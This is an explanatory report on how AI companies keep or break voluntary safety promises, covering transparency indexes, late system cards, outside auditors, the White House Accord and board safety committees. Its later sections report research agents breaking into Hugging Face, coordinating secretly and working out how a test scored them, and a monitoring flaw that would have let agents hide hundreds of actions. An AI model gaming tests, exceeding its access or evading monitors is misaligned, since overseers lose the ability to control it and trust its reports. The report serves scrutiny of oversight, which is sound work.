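Companies tend to judge their own compliance generously. Meta claimed that publishing material about its models met its promise to share information, but Wang and colleagues gave points only for sharing information that was not already public. Salesforce cited a programme that rewards people for finding security flaws, but did not specify that it covered the company's AI systems.

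### Weak compliance

A company can keep a promise in a way that achieves little. A year after the first companies signed, Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* reported that Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher who ran AI Lab Watch, had found that most companies technically met most commitments. But Google, Microsoft and Meta excluded jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safeguards, from their reward programmes. Stein-Perlman believed the commitments' wording was loose enough to allow this.

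Stein-Perlman also reported that OpenAI's programme excluded all problems with its models, although the commitment covers them. Wang and colleagues later gave OpenAI full marks for rewards because it had expanded the programme to include model issues. Stein-Perlman found no sign that Microsoft or Meta tested whether their models could copy themselves, which the White House text mentions explicitly. Meta replied that it tested for autonomous cyberattack abilities, which could be a precursor. Its argument about risk is reasonable, but the commitment is to give attention to self-replication itself.

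The same article cites a Washington Post report on GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024. An OpenAI whistleblower told the newspaper that the company had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe, and had squeezed the tests into a week. "We basically failed at the process," the person said. OpenAI told the Post that it had not cut corners, but conceded that the launch had been stressful for its teams. The White House promise requires red-teaming before a major release but sets no minimum length for it, so it is hard to call a week of tests a breach.

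### Late reports on Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public on 25 March 2025 without a system card. It had promised the White House that it would publish reports on significant new models, and at Seoul it had promised to be open about how it carried out its commitments. Google said the release was experimental and that the card would follow when the model became generally available. It published a short card 22 days after the release and details of its tests for dangerous capabilities on 28 April, after 34 days.

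In August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter, organised by the campaign group PauseAI, that accused Google of failing to honour its Seoul commitments. Google told TIME that it was fulfilling them, and that Britain's AI Security Institute and other outsiders had tested the model. It acknowledged that the institute received the model only after its release.

Google could defend itself on the wording, because neither promise sets a deadline for publication. Calling the release experimental is a weaker defence, because anybody could use the model. A report is partly meant to let people judge a model before they rely on it, and by late April people had been using this one for a month. The letter had no formal consequence, and the Seoul text gave no minister or regulator the power to demand the documents.

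xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, went further. It released Grok 4 on 9 July 2025 with no system card at all. Researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic criticised this publicly, which is unusual among competitors. Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to xAI, replied that the company had tested the model for dangerous capabilities, but xAI did not publish the results at the time. It published a card on 20 August, six weeks after the release.

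xAI never signed the White House commitments, so the relevant promise is the one it made at Seoul, which is vague about what to publish for each model. A clearer breach concerns its safety framework. In February 2025 xAI published a draft and promised a revised version within three months. It missed that date, which the Midas Project pointed out in May, and published the new version on the same day as the Grok 4 card. Because the promise had a date, nobody needed to argue about whether xAI had kept it.

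The delay in publishing a system card for Grok 4 seems to have harmed xAI little. Five days after the model's launch, the US Department of Defense announced contracts worth up to $200 million each with xAI, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The department, a large customer, could have made a system card a condition of the contract, but evidently did not think the missing one was a reason to wait.

### A fifth of OpenAI's computing power

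In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team on "superalignment", the problem of maintaining human control over AI systems much more intelligent than people. It said it would dedicate 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to this problem over the next four years.

The team's two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that it had sometimes struggled to get computing power and that safety had taken second place to "shiny products". Altman responded by agreeing that the company had a lot more to do on safety. Fortune then reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that the team had never received anything close to 20% and that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down its requests.

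Five US senators asked OpenAI in July 2024 whether it would honour the pledge. Soon afterwards Altman wrote that, as the company had said the previous July, it was committed to devoting at least 20% of its computing resources to safety work across the whole company. This promise was broader than the original pledge, which covered one research problem. It could include filters for current products, tests before release and much else that OpenAI needed to do anyway. But it could also involve far more computing power, since the original pledge counted only what OpenAI had secured at the time, and its total has grown enormously since 2023.

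The evidence that OpenAI kept the original team short of computing power is fairly strong, because a named leader of the team described a shortage and several people gave Fortune similar accounts. Proving that OpenAI broke its pledge is harder, because the pledge has no annual target and its four years run until July 2027. OpenAI also has not published figures that would let an outsider calculate how much computing power it has provided. OpenAI kept its customers even though respected researchers left over its treatment of safety.

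### Promises that cost something

Anthropic has kept at least one expensive promise. Its safety framework required stronger safeguards for any model that it could not show to be below its threshold for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. When it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it could not rule out that the model had reached the threshold, so it applied the safeguards. These included filters that use extra computing power and sometimes block harmless questions from paying customers. The company could have argued that its tests were inconclusive and released the model without the safeguards.

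But eight days before the release, Anthropic had narrowed the security half of the same standard so that it no longer required protecting the model's weights against sophisticated insiders. Anthropic described this change as a clarification of scope.

In April 2026 Anthropic held back a more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, from general release. The model was exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws, and Anthropic offered it only to selected organisations that would use it for defence. This gave them time to repair their systems before attackers had anything similar, but Anthropic gave up the revenue from a general launch. According to the model's system card, the company's safety framework had not required the restriction. The decision therefore shows that a developer will sometimes give up revenue for safety, but it is weaker evidence about whether a written promise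 would have forced it to. Anthropic may also have had other reasons, because demand for computing power was high and withholding a model as too dangerous attracts attention.

OpenAI likewise shelved GPT-6.1 Astra on its own judgement. Companies may also hold back unsafe models more often than is publicly known, because a company that drops one during development has no release to announce.

### Grades for safety

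Two rankings are meant to track companies' conduct over time. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine companies twice a year on how responsibly they handle risk. Seven outside experts review public documents, news reports and the companies' survey answers, then award grades on 37 indicators in six areas, including risk assessment, safety frameworks and information sharing. The scores follow the American scale, on which an A is 4.0.

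| Company | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 | Summer 2026 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | 2.01 |
| Meta | D | D+ | 1.32 |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) | D | D- | 0.88 |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | 0.87 |
| xAI | D | F | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | D | F | 0.47 |
| Mistral | not graded | F | 0.33 |

The reviewers concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned pledges to pause if their systems came near certain danger thresholds. Companies got their worst grades for existential safety, meaning preparation for AI that could escape human control, and none scored above a D+ in that category.

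The index is open to several criticisms. The institute campaigns on AI risk and organised a 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that several panel members share the institute's concerns. Reviewers who thought catastrophe unlikely would presumably give less weight to preparing for it. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) points out that the scores do not certify how safely any particular model performs in use. A grade may also change because of a new reviewer or a higher standard.

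Mistral, which publishes the weights of its models, told Axios that the approach penalises open developers. It argued that its customers decide how to adapt and deploy a model and can add the controls they need, and that outside scrutiny of open models is a check on a few companies deciding in private what is safe. This is a fair objection to any indicator that assumes the developer controls how people use a model. But it doesn't explain Mistral's F for risk assessment or its D- for information sharing, since a company can test a model and publish the results before it releases the weights. Mistral also did not answer the survey.

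Stanford University's Foundation Model Transparency Index measures only how much developers disclose. It scores them on 100 yes-or-no questions about topics such as training data, computing power, risks and how people use the model. In the December 2025 edition, thirteen companies averaged about 41 points out of 100. IBM led with 95, and xAI and Midjourney, which makes an image generator, tied for last with 14. Two of the people behind the White House study, Kevin Klyman and Rishi Bommasani, also work on this index, and the study's method was adapted from it.

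Disclosure is easier to check than responsibility, so the Stanford scores depend less on the scorers' opinions. But a company could get a high score by describing poor safeguards in detail. The index is also not meant to measure safety, and it gives a question about the source of training data as much weight as one about dangerous capabilities. A company's result depends heavily on what is being measured. Meta scored 67% in the White House study, 31 out of 100 at Stanford and a D+ from the Future of Life Institute.

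### Whether publicity changed anything

Bad publicity is the only penalty for breaking most of these promises, and it works only if companies care enough about it to change what they do.

The best evidence that companies keep their promises comes from Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index. Its first edition, in October 2023, gave developers an average score of 37 out of 100. Stanford then asked companies to submit their own reports, and by May 2024 the average had risen to 58. Either the low scores or simply the request led developers to disclose an average of about 17 items each that they had not made public before.

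The improvement did not last. Between the 2024 and 2025 editions, Meta fell from 60 to 31 and Mistral from 55 to 18. The 2025 edition rewrote many of the questions, made some harder and covered a different list of companies, so its average of 41 is not strictly comparable with the 2024 average of 58. But some companies that had been willing to answer in 2024 were clearly unwilling a year later, when competition was fiercer and the index was no longer new.

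Max Tegmark, chair of the Future of Life Institute, told Axios that the institute's survey of AI companies was "already having an impact in internal discussions" and took the companies' participation as a sign that they care, though he has an interest in believing this. Five companies took part in the summer of 2026, the same number as in the previous edition. In *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*, Cumming (2025) had presented that earlier turnout as a win for transparency. The share taking part then fell because the index had added a ninth company. Over the same period, xAI and DeepSeek dropped to an F, and neither showed any visible sign of being troubled by the grade.

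Public criticism may have sped up the release of the missing documents for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4, though Google had already promised a model card and might have published it later anyway. In November 2025, Google published a model card for Gemini 3 Pro on the day of the launch. The earlier criticism may have prompted this, but the European Union's rules for developers of general-purpose models, which require documentation, had also taken effect by then, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed.

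Publicity has mostly led companies to publish documents, which take little effort to produce. There is much less evidence that it makes a company keep promises that would cause it to fall behind its competitors. Four leading developers retreated from their pledges to pause although journalists, campaigners and the index's reviewers were watching, and the coverage did not make them reverse course. In the terms used earlier, the reputational loss L can outweigh the small benefit of not publishing a report, but it is rarely as large as the gain from releasing a model months sooner.

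Rankings may influence companies more through other people than directly. Wang and colleagues cite Kogen (2024), who studied an older index that ranks technology and telecommunications companies on how they treat their users' rights. Kogen found that the index gave campaigners clear, newsworthy information they could use, based on internal documents and interviews with people at 11 companies and 14 civil society groups. The British parliamentarians' letter similarly relied on a record of dates that researchers and reporters had already compiled. A buyer or legislator could use the same record to set conditions.

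A company that publishes a candid account of a failed test may attract more attention from critics than one that publishes nothing. Wang and colleagues scored silence as zero, which is unfair to a company that keeps its promise in private but reduces the advantage of saying nothing.

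## Outside testers and auditors

Outsiders with permission to look inside a company can tell whether it is keeping its promises in private or ignoring them, which nobody can tell from a public scorecard. Outside evaluators test a developer's models, while external auditors use non-public information to check the company's claims and practices against a standard. People often use "evaluator" and "auditor" interchangeably, so a company that has let outsiders test one model can sound as if it has opened its whole business to inspection.

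### What a test can show, and what takes an audit

Testers can prove that a model has a dangerous ability, for example by getting it to write a working program that exploits a software flaw. Failing to get such a program proves much less. Suppose testers send a model 300 harmful requests, picked at random from those that criminals would send, and it refuses them all. A model that complied with 1% of such requests would have only about a 5% chance of passing this test, because 0.99 multiplied by itself 300 times is roughly 0.05. The testers can therefore be fairly confident that the true rate is below 1%. A rate slightly below 1% could still mean many harmful answers from a service that handles millions of requests a day. Criminals also don't pick requests at random, since they reuse the ones that work.

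A test result applies only to the model tested, with the settings it had that day. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes several ways this can mislead people. A developer runs many models at once, and the public one may be the best behaved. Testing ChatGPT in early July 2026 would have revealed nothing about the research model that was about to break into Hugging Face. A developer can also change a model's filters or give it new tools after the test. Parts that are safe separately may be dangerous together, as when software combines many harmless-looking answers into an attack. And thieves who copy the weights from a badly guarded server can run the model without the public service's filters.

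Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine the whole company, including its computing hardware and how its managers make decisions. Records of computing power could reveal a large training run that nobody had mentioned. An auditor can find out whether staff ran the tests the company describes, and whether managers waited for the results before releasing the model. But the value of an audit depends on the standard it uses. A company could pass by fully following its own safety framework, even if it had set the thresholds so high that no model would ever reach them.

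The paper lists 48 contributors. Several work for organisations that test or certify products, such as METR, Apollo Research and UL Solutions, and would benefit if audits became common.

### From claim to follow-up

Suppose a developer claims that it tests every new model for its ability to help with biological weapons and releases none that reaches the developer's threshold. An auditor first has to establish whether "every new model" includes updates and models for internal use, what score counts as reaching the threshold, and who can grant an exception.

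The auditor then needs a standard to judge the company by. Brundage and colleagues recommend using the company's own policies, the law and the industry's best practice, because a company judged only by its own policies would do well by promising little. They also want auditors to choose their own measures. Stelling and colleagues found that none of twelve safety frameworks gave a measurable target for safeguards against misuse, so an auditor could not rely on those frameworks alone to measure those safeguards.

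The auditor would want the raw test results, a version of the model without its safeguards, the record of the release decision, and interviews with the people involved. The dates on the documents would show whether the tests came before the decision. Companies worry about leaks, so auditors may have to work on company premises with company laptops. Companies planning a merger solve the same problem by showing their secrets only to a "clean team" that takes no part in decisions where the information would create a conflict of interest.

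Who picks the evidence matters a great deal. If a company has made 1,000 decisions about changing its models and skipped a required test in ten of them, an auditor who reads 50 of the records at random has about a 40% chance of finding at least one of the ten. If the company picks the 50, the chance may be zero. When a company refuses access without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues want auditors to hold the refusal against it, as standards for financial auditors already provide.

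The auditor should state in the report how confident they are in the finding and what they did not examine. The company can correct factual errors but should have no influence over the conclusion. Its board, and in some cases a regulator, would receive the full report, while the public might get a version with the secrets removed. Somebody then has to check that the company has fixed the problems. The auditor should specify which changes would make the report invalid, because a new model or tool can put it out of date within days.

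### Four levels of assurance

Auditors use the word "assurance" for the confidence that a report justifies. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, or AALs, for audits of frontier developers. They stress that their cost estimates are very uncertain.

| Level | Length | What auditors can examine | What they could still miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of a model, with filters on and off, plus some internal documents and key staff | Anything the company hides, and gaps between its documents and its practice | $300,000–600,000 |
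| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Some of the models' inner workings, samples of training logs, records of decisions, staff in several departments | Problems outside the samples, secret training runs, skilled fraud | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | All models and their weights, any decision, and internal messages about safety, with continuous monitoring | Extremely sophisticated deception, tampered chips | Several million dollars a year |
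| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | All of this, plus tamper-evident logs, hardware checks and unannounced inspections by several teams | Methods of cheating that nobody has thought of | Several million dollars a year |

The largest step is from AAL-2 to AAL-3. At AAL-2, auditors can catch carelessness and cherry-picked results, but they assume the company is not actively deceiving them. At AAL-3, they also look for concealment, and someone other than the company has to pay them. Brundage and colleagues think AAL-4 might be needed to verify an agreement on AI safety between the United States and China, where neither side would trust the other's claims.

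In January 2026 they called AAL-1 the peak of current practice and counted METR's review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risks among the first examples. They recommended AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced. They expected AAL-2 to become practical by mid-2026. They thought AAL-3 and AAL-4 might follow in 2027, but only with heavy investment.

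The price of an outside audit is unlikely to deter the largest developers, which take in billions of dollars a year. It is harder to find enough qualified auditors and to persuade companies to show them secrets.

An assurance level describes how thoroughly the auditors investigated, not how safe the company is. An AAL-3 audit could conclude with great confidence that a company's safeguards are very poor. If AI companies start to advertise their assurance levels, customers will probably mistake them for safety ratings. Financial auditors have long struggled with a similar misunderstanding, which Brundage and colleagues call an "expectations gap", in which the public thinks an audit guarantees there is no fraud but auditors promise much less.

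### Government tests before release

Britain's AI Security Institute and the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation test some models before release, under agreements with the developers. According to Brundage and colleagues, these tests have found safety problems that the developers fixed before release. These fixes are better evidence for outside testing than a published report would be, because they show that the testers' findings changed the product.

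The public usually learns the results after a model's release, if at all. For example, the two institutes tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release in October 2024 but published their joint report about four weeks afterwards, so the first customers adopted the model without seeing the report.

These agreements give neither institute the power to demand a model or delay a launch. Google gave Gemini 2.5 Pro to the British institute only after releasing it. In June 2026 President Trump ordered officials to set up a system for examining frontier models before their public release, but the system is also voluntary. *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Crowell & Moring, suggests that he was reacting to the models' cybersecurity risks.

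Brundage and colleagues advise against having governments do all the auditing, because governments find it hard to recruit and keep enough specialists, and because this would concentrate power over AI in one institution. In their plan, private auditors do most of the work, while the government sets minimum standards, accredits the auditors and punishes negligent ones. However, a private auditor paid by the company it audits is more likely to be lenient than a government institute, which has no fee to lose. Governments also hold secret information about weapons and foreign spies, and Brundage and colleagues accept that AAL-4 would probably need government involvement.

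### Investigators at OpenAI

After the break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI gave outsiders access that few evaluators had ever had, and they learned things that nobody could have learned by testing a released model. Two AI safety non-profits, METR and Redwood Research, published independent reports on the incident on 26 August 2026. METR found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. Hugging Face's investigators had thought the agents were after the test's answers, but METR concluded that they seemed mainly to be working out how the test scored them.

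METR and Redwood had also tried out a broader kind of inspection at OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that each sent one researcher, who could see internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff. OpenAI employees accompanied the researchers on site, and the devices the researchers used never left the building.

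The researchers examined OpenAI's system for monitoring its own agents. They found several vulnerabilities, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions. A company might promise to monitor its agents, and customers would have no way of knowing that the monitoring had such vulnerabilities.

The follow-up was weaker. OpenAI told the researchers that it had patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary from which the company could remove sensitive information. Readers cannot judge how much is missing because METR and Redwood could not independently disclose what OpenAI had removed. METR and Redwood said they expected future evaluations to be more transparent.

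### What became of the September pledges

In September 2026 Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to letting outside evaluators work inside the company with access similar to an employee's. Sam Altman pledged on 12 September that OpenAI would do the same. Both companies have since let evaluators in, but on very different terms.

Anthropic announced its arrangement on 15 October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Six METR employees received company computers, office space and internal tools broadly comparable to those of Anthropic's risk teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. Anthropic's staff may talk to them as they would to colleagues, except about customer data, legally privileged information and details of how the models are built.

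METR can publish its assessments without Anthropic's approval. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) explains that Anthropic can require redactions in "narrow and predefined" categories, but METR may tell the public whether it considers the redactions justified. So far only METR has this degree of access. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, does more limited reviews and needs Anthropic's approval to publish. Anthropic also uses the consultancy Accenture as an evaluator. Accenture has a separate partnership with Anthropic to bring Claude models to large companies, which is awkward because Anthropic's own criteria require evaluators to be financially independent of the company they assess.

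METR soon had to use its right to discuss redactions. On 5 November it published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), on how far AI is speeding up the company's research. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it removed confidential details because they might help other developers move faster.

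That reason is plausible, since a detailed account of how Anthropic speeds up its research would help its rivals. But it could justify removing most of what an outsider needs to judge this risk. Anthropic also had the right to redact any non-public information from the post, although three weeks earlier it had announced only narrow categories for redaction. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers at least know how much they are taking on trust.

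Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." Anthropic had compared its evaluators to the examiners whom regulators station inside the largest banks. Krell replied that big banks get whole teams of examiners, with decades of established practice behind them. METR also reports to nobody with power over Anthropic, while bank examiners report to a regulator.

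OpenAI named four assessors on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, each with a narrow task. Apollo Research is investigating whether models covertly work against their developers' intentions and whether OpenAI would notice. METR is looking for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model learns from rewards. Transluce has six weeks to examine the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests. Goodfire studies models' inner workings, chiefly to help OpenAI's own researchers, so its role is closer to a contractor's than an auditor's.

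Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months and will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not to remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls Apollo's right to explain the limits of its work an essential part of the agreement.

The restriction on publishing what employees say is more troubling. Apollo cannot publish information from conversations with staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say that it refused. The rule protects OpenAI from rumours, but an employee's memory may be the only evidence that a test was skipped.

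Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall well short of Altman's pledge. The assessors have no access to the company's Slack messages and can talk only to certain people. None of them is checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, which is the main thing an auditor would do. Mowshowitz also quotes three safety researchers who consider the arrangement a retreat from the pledge. All three had worked closely on METR's Hugging Face report, and OpenAI had recently dismissed them. One of them, Mikita Balesni, recalls asking colleagues "Why are we having these conversations at all?" after seeing outside auditors negotiate for small improvements in access.

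OpenAI says its rules balance deep access against security and confidentiality, and that the industry has yet to settle on norms for such work. It calls this a first phase. METR and Transluce may both do further assessments, and Transluce's would cover how test results affect release decisions, which would come much closer to an audit of OpenAI's promises. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI also says the assessments support its commitments under the White House Accord, which asks for much less than Altman had pledged.

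### The White House Accord

President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026 with leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes most of the text. Each company commits to four layers of control:

1. internal controls that monitor what its models can do and how well they are aligned, during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and that ensure the models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways";
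2. an internal team that ensures the controls, monitoring and detection are operating as intended, and that the company fixes any problems;
3. an independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses whether the controls, monitoring and detection are operating as intended;
4. an independent committee of the board that oversees this work, receives reports from the internal teams and the outside auditors, and ensures that the company fixes any problems.

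The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards and best practices. Crowell & Moring warn that these meetings may raise antitrust concerns.

The first layer covers models that attack other companies during a test, which the 2023 White House commitments did not address. But the Accord, which Trump called morally binding, has no legal force. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) notes that it creates no new regulatory requirements. The signatories accept only that "over time, it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". Congress is considering the FRONTIER Act, which includes many of the same principles.

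The Accord originally had no deadlines. On 3 December, government officials and the companies agreed on some, according to a White House statement reported by CNA. By 31 December 2026, the companies are to form the internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for introducing the internal controls. By 31 January 2027, they are to have minimum standards for those controls in place, and they "will aim" to have the board committee meet to review compliance.

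Outsiders can check parts of the Accord because it sets dates. In January, for example, a journalist can ask each company who its auditor is. But a company that has said only that it aims to hold a board meeting does not break its promise if the meeting never happens. The order of the dates is also odd, because the auditors may arrive a month before there are minimum standards to audit against.

Even a diligent auditor could approve weak controls, because the auditor has to assess whether the controls operate "as intended", and the company decides what it intends. A filter designed to stop half of all dangerous requests operates as intended if it stops half. The four layers also don't include any duty to publish the auditor's findings.

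The Accord also leaves the choice of auditor to the companies. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it does not set up a common, government-appointed auditor or specify a single testing method. Avani Desai, the chief executive of the security assessment firm Schellman, thinks this is a serious flaw. She objects in *Schellman CEO* (Desai, 2026) that the Accord does not define who is qualified to do the work, what makes them independent or how they should handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could meet the same commitment with assessments of very different quality. One might hire a firm that had helped to design the controls it was now reviewing, or agree on a scope so narrow that it excluded the largest risks.

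Desai's firm, Schellman, sells accredited AI assurance and would gain from rules that required accreditation, but her description of the gap is accurate. Her remedies, such as minimum qualifications, disclosed conflicts of interest and independent quality reviews, resemble those of Brundage and colleagues, who also propose a body to audit the auditors.

### Audit laws in Illinois and California

Two American states have begun to write auditing rules into law. Illinois requires safety audits under SB 315, so developers there, unlike signatories of the Accord, cannot drop an audit when it becomes inconvenient.

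Crowell & Moring report that California's new laws create a process for validating AI auditors, which Desai found missing from the Accord. The laws came from two bills, AB 1405 and SB 813. The 2025 version of AB 1405 would have required AI auditors to enrol with a state agency and let people report their misconduct.

SB 813 began as a plan for the state to approve private organisations that would certify developers. An early version offered certified developers some protection from lawsuits. This would have given them a strong reason to get certified, but also a reason to look for the most lenient certifier. A state that offers such protection has to supervise the certifiers closely.

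Requiring audits and vetting auditors each achieve little alone, because a developer could hire anybody to do a required audit or choose not to use a vetted auditor. The recommendations that California published in November would combine the two by requiring tests by state-licensed auditors.

### Who pays the auditor

A well-qualified auditor can still go easy on a client. Brundage and colleagues cite Enron and Wirecard, two companies that collapsed after accounting frauds, as examples of what can happen when auditors earn most of their revenue from a few large clients. Only a handful of companies develop frontier AI, so firms that specialise in auditing them could easily become just as dependent on a few clients.

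The best evidence on whether paying auditors differently helps comes from factories in India. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), by the economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan, reports a two-year randomised trial in Gujarat. The state required certain factories to have an outside auditor measure their pollution every year and report to the regulator. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor.

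The trial covered 473 factories. The economists assigned about half of them to a new system, while the rest kept the old one. Under the new system, the economists assigned auditors to factories at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, so the auditors no longer depended on the factories they inspected. Independent engineers repeated a random sample of the auditors' measurements. In the second year, the auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

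Under the old system, auditors reported that about 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particles in the air, when the true figure was about 59%. Many of the false readings were just below the limit. Under the new system, auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard.

Factories under the new system also cut their pollution by a modest 0.21 standard deviations on average, and most of the reduction came from the worst polluters. These factories had the most to fear from an honest report because the regulator could impose heavy penalties, including closure. The trial is unusually strong evidence because the economists measured both the honesty of the reports and the pollution that the reports were supposed to reduce.

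Its main lesson applies fairly well to AI. Developers also choose their evaluators and negotiate the terms, so an evaluator who wants more work has a reason to please them. Developers could instead pay into a common fund, and an independent body could assign auditors and pay them from it. A second team could repeat some of the tests, or reread some of the files, to check whether the auditors had reported them honestly. But the economists changed how auditors were assigned, paid and checked at the same time, so a government that copied only one of these changes could not count on the same results.

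Other features of the trial are harder to reproduce. Gujarat had hundreds of factories and many auditors who could do the same job. Only a few organisations can test a frontier model for deception, and they specialise, so there would be little room to assign them at random. Pollution also has a legal limit and can be measured with an instrument. Two honest auditors with the same evidence could disagree about whether a developer's safeguards are adequate, which makes it difficult to pay them for accuracy.

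Changing who pays evaluators would still leave them dependent on developers for access. METR has said that it takes no payment from developers for its evaluations, but it still needs their permission to see anything that is not public. A company may not invite back an evaluator that publishes a harsh report. Unlike a common fund, a legal right of access would address this problem.

The factories in Gujarat had no such choice about being audited, and their auditors reported to a regulator that could shut the factories down. Under the Accord, an auditor who finds that a developer's controls do not work will report to a committee of the developer's own board.

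## Boards, internal safety teams and employees

Companies that signed the Accord will aim to have a board committee review their controls by the end of January 2027. How much a committee achieves will depend on what it can see and stop. OpenAI has had such a committee since 2024, so there is already a record to examine.

Most of the work of deciding on a release happens well below the board. Researchers test the model, a safety team judges whether the results cross a threshold and whether the safeguards are good enough, and senior managers decide. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, the company's leaders accept or reject it, and the board can reverse their decision. A safety researcher can delay a release by asking for more evidence, but her managers can overrule her. Directors have the power to stop a release, but they rely mostly on what managers choose to tell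 them.

### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI created its Safety and Security Committee in May 2024 to advise its board, with Sam Altman as a member. By September it had become an independent oversight committee with authority to delay releases, according to OpenAI's *Update on safety and security practices* (2024). Altman left the committee, and Zico Kolter, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University, became its chair.

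In October 2025 OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors may weigh a public purpose against profit. A charity, the OpenAI Foundation, controls it. The attorneys general of California and Delaware agreed not to object, on conditions that included the powers of OpenAI's safety committee. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) sets out the arrangement.

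The committee belongs to the Foundation, whose board also appoints and can remove the company's directors. Kolter cannot sit on the company's board, but he can attend all its meetings and receives the same safety information as its directors. His committee can require safeguards or halt a release even if OpenAI's own thresholds would allow it. Delaware News (2025) also lists this power among Delaware's terms.

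On safety and security issues, the company's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, not shareholders' profits. They must therefore leave G, the gain from breaking a promise, out of the calculation. The rule still leaves them latitude, because a director can sincerely believe that humanity benefits when OpenAI stays ahead of less careful rivals.

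In November 2025, Kolter would not say whether the committee had ever halted a release, citing the confidentiality of its work (The Independent's *Who is Zico Kolter?*). He testified in May 2026 in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Not For Private Gain (2026), a report by critics of the restructuring, quotes his testimony that the committee had "formally requested a delay" of models twice. He also said that its requests for more data had caused delays at other times, and that he recalled no pushback. His testimony is good evidence that the committee has real power over releases. But the public does not know which models he meant, how long the delays lasted or how much they cost OpenAI.

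It is also unclear how much information reaches the committee. On 27 June 2026 OpenAI's responders linked suspicious agent activity to the test that later led to the Hugging Face break-in, but advised that stopping it "was not required". Not For Private Gain found no public record of whether the committee had heard about the earlier warnings, and no sign that its members, who are part-time directors, have their own staff. In November OpenAI wrote that its safety determinations "may be" reviewed with the Safety Advisory Group and overseen by the committee, so it did not promise that the committee would see each one.

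Most of the OpenAI Foundation directors who supervise the company also sit on its board. When Not For Private Gain published its report, Kolter was the only exception, and two directors appointed in July ran companies that were significant OpenAI customers. OpenAI had promised the attorneys general a second director who would serve only the Foundation. The Foundation has since announced one, Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher who also joined the committee and is a non-voting observer on the company's board. He advises the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation, where he will recuse himself from OpenAI matters and all model evaluations.

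Unlike most safety promises, the committee's powers can be enforced from outside the company, because California can take disputes over the memorandum to a court in San Francisco. But OpenAI can materially change the committee's authority without the attorney general's consent, as long as it notifies him first.

### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, but it has tried to solve the problem through the choice of directors. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust has five trustees with no financial stake in the company. The existing trustees choose new ones in consultation with Anthropic. According to Anthropic, directors appointed by the Trust became a majority of the board in 2026, when the Trust appointed Vas Narasimhan, the head of the drug company Novartis. The Trust now elects four of the seven directors and can generally remove them.

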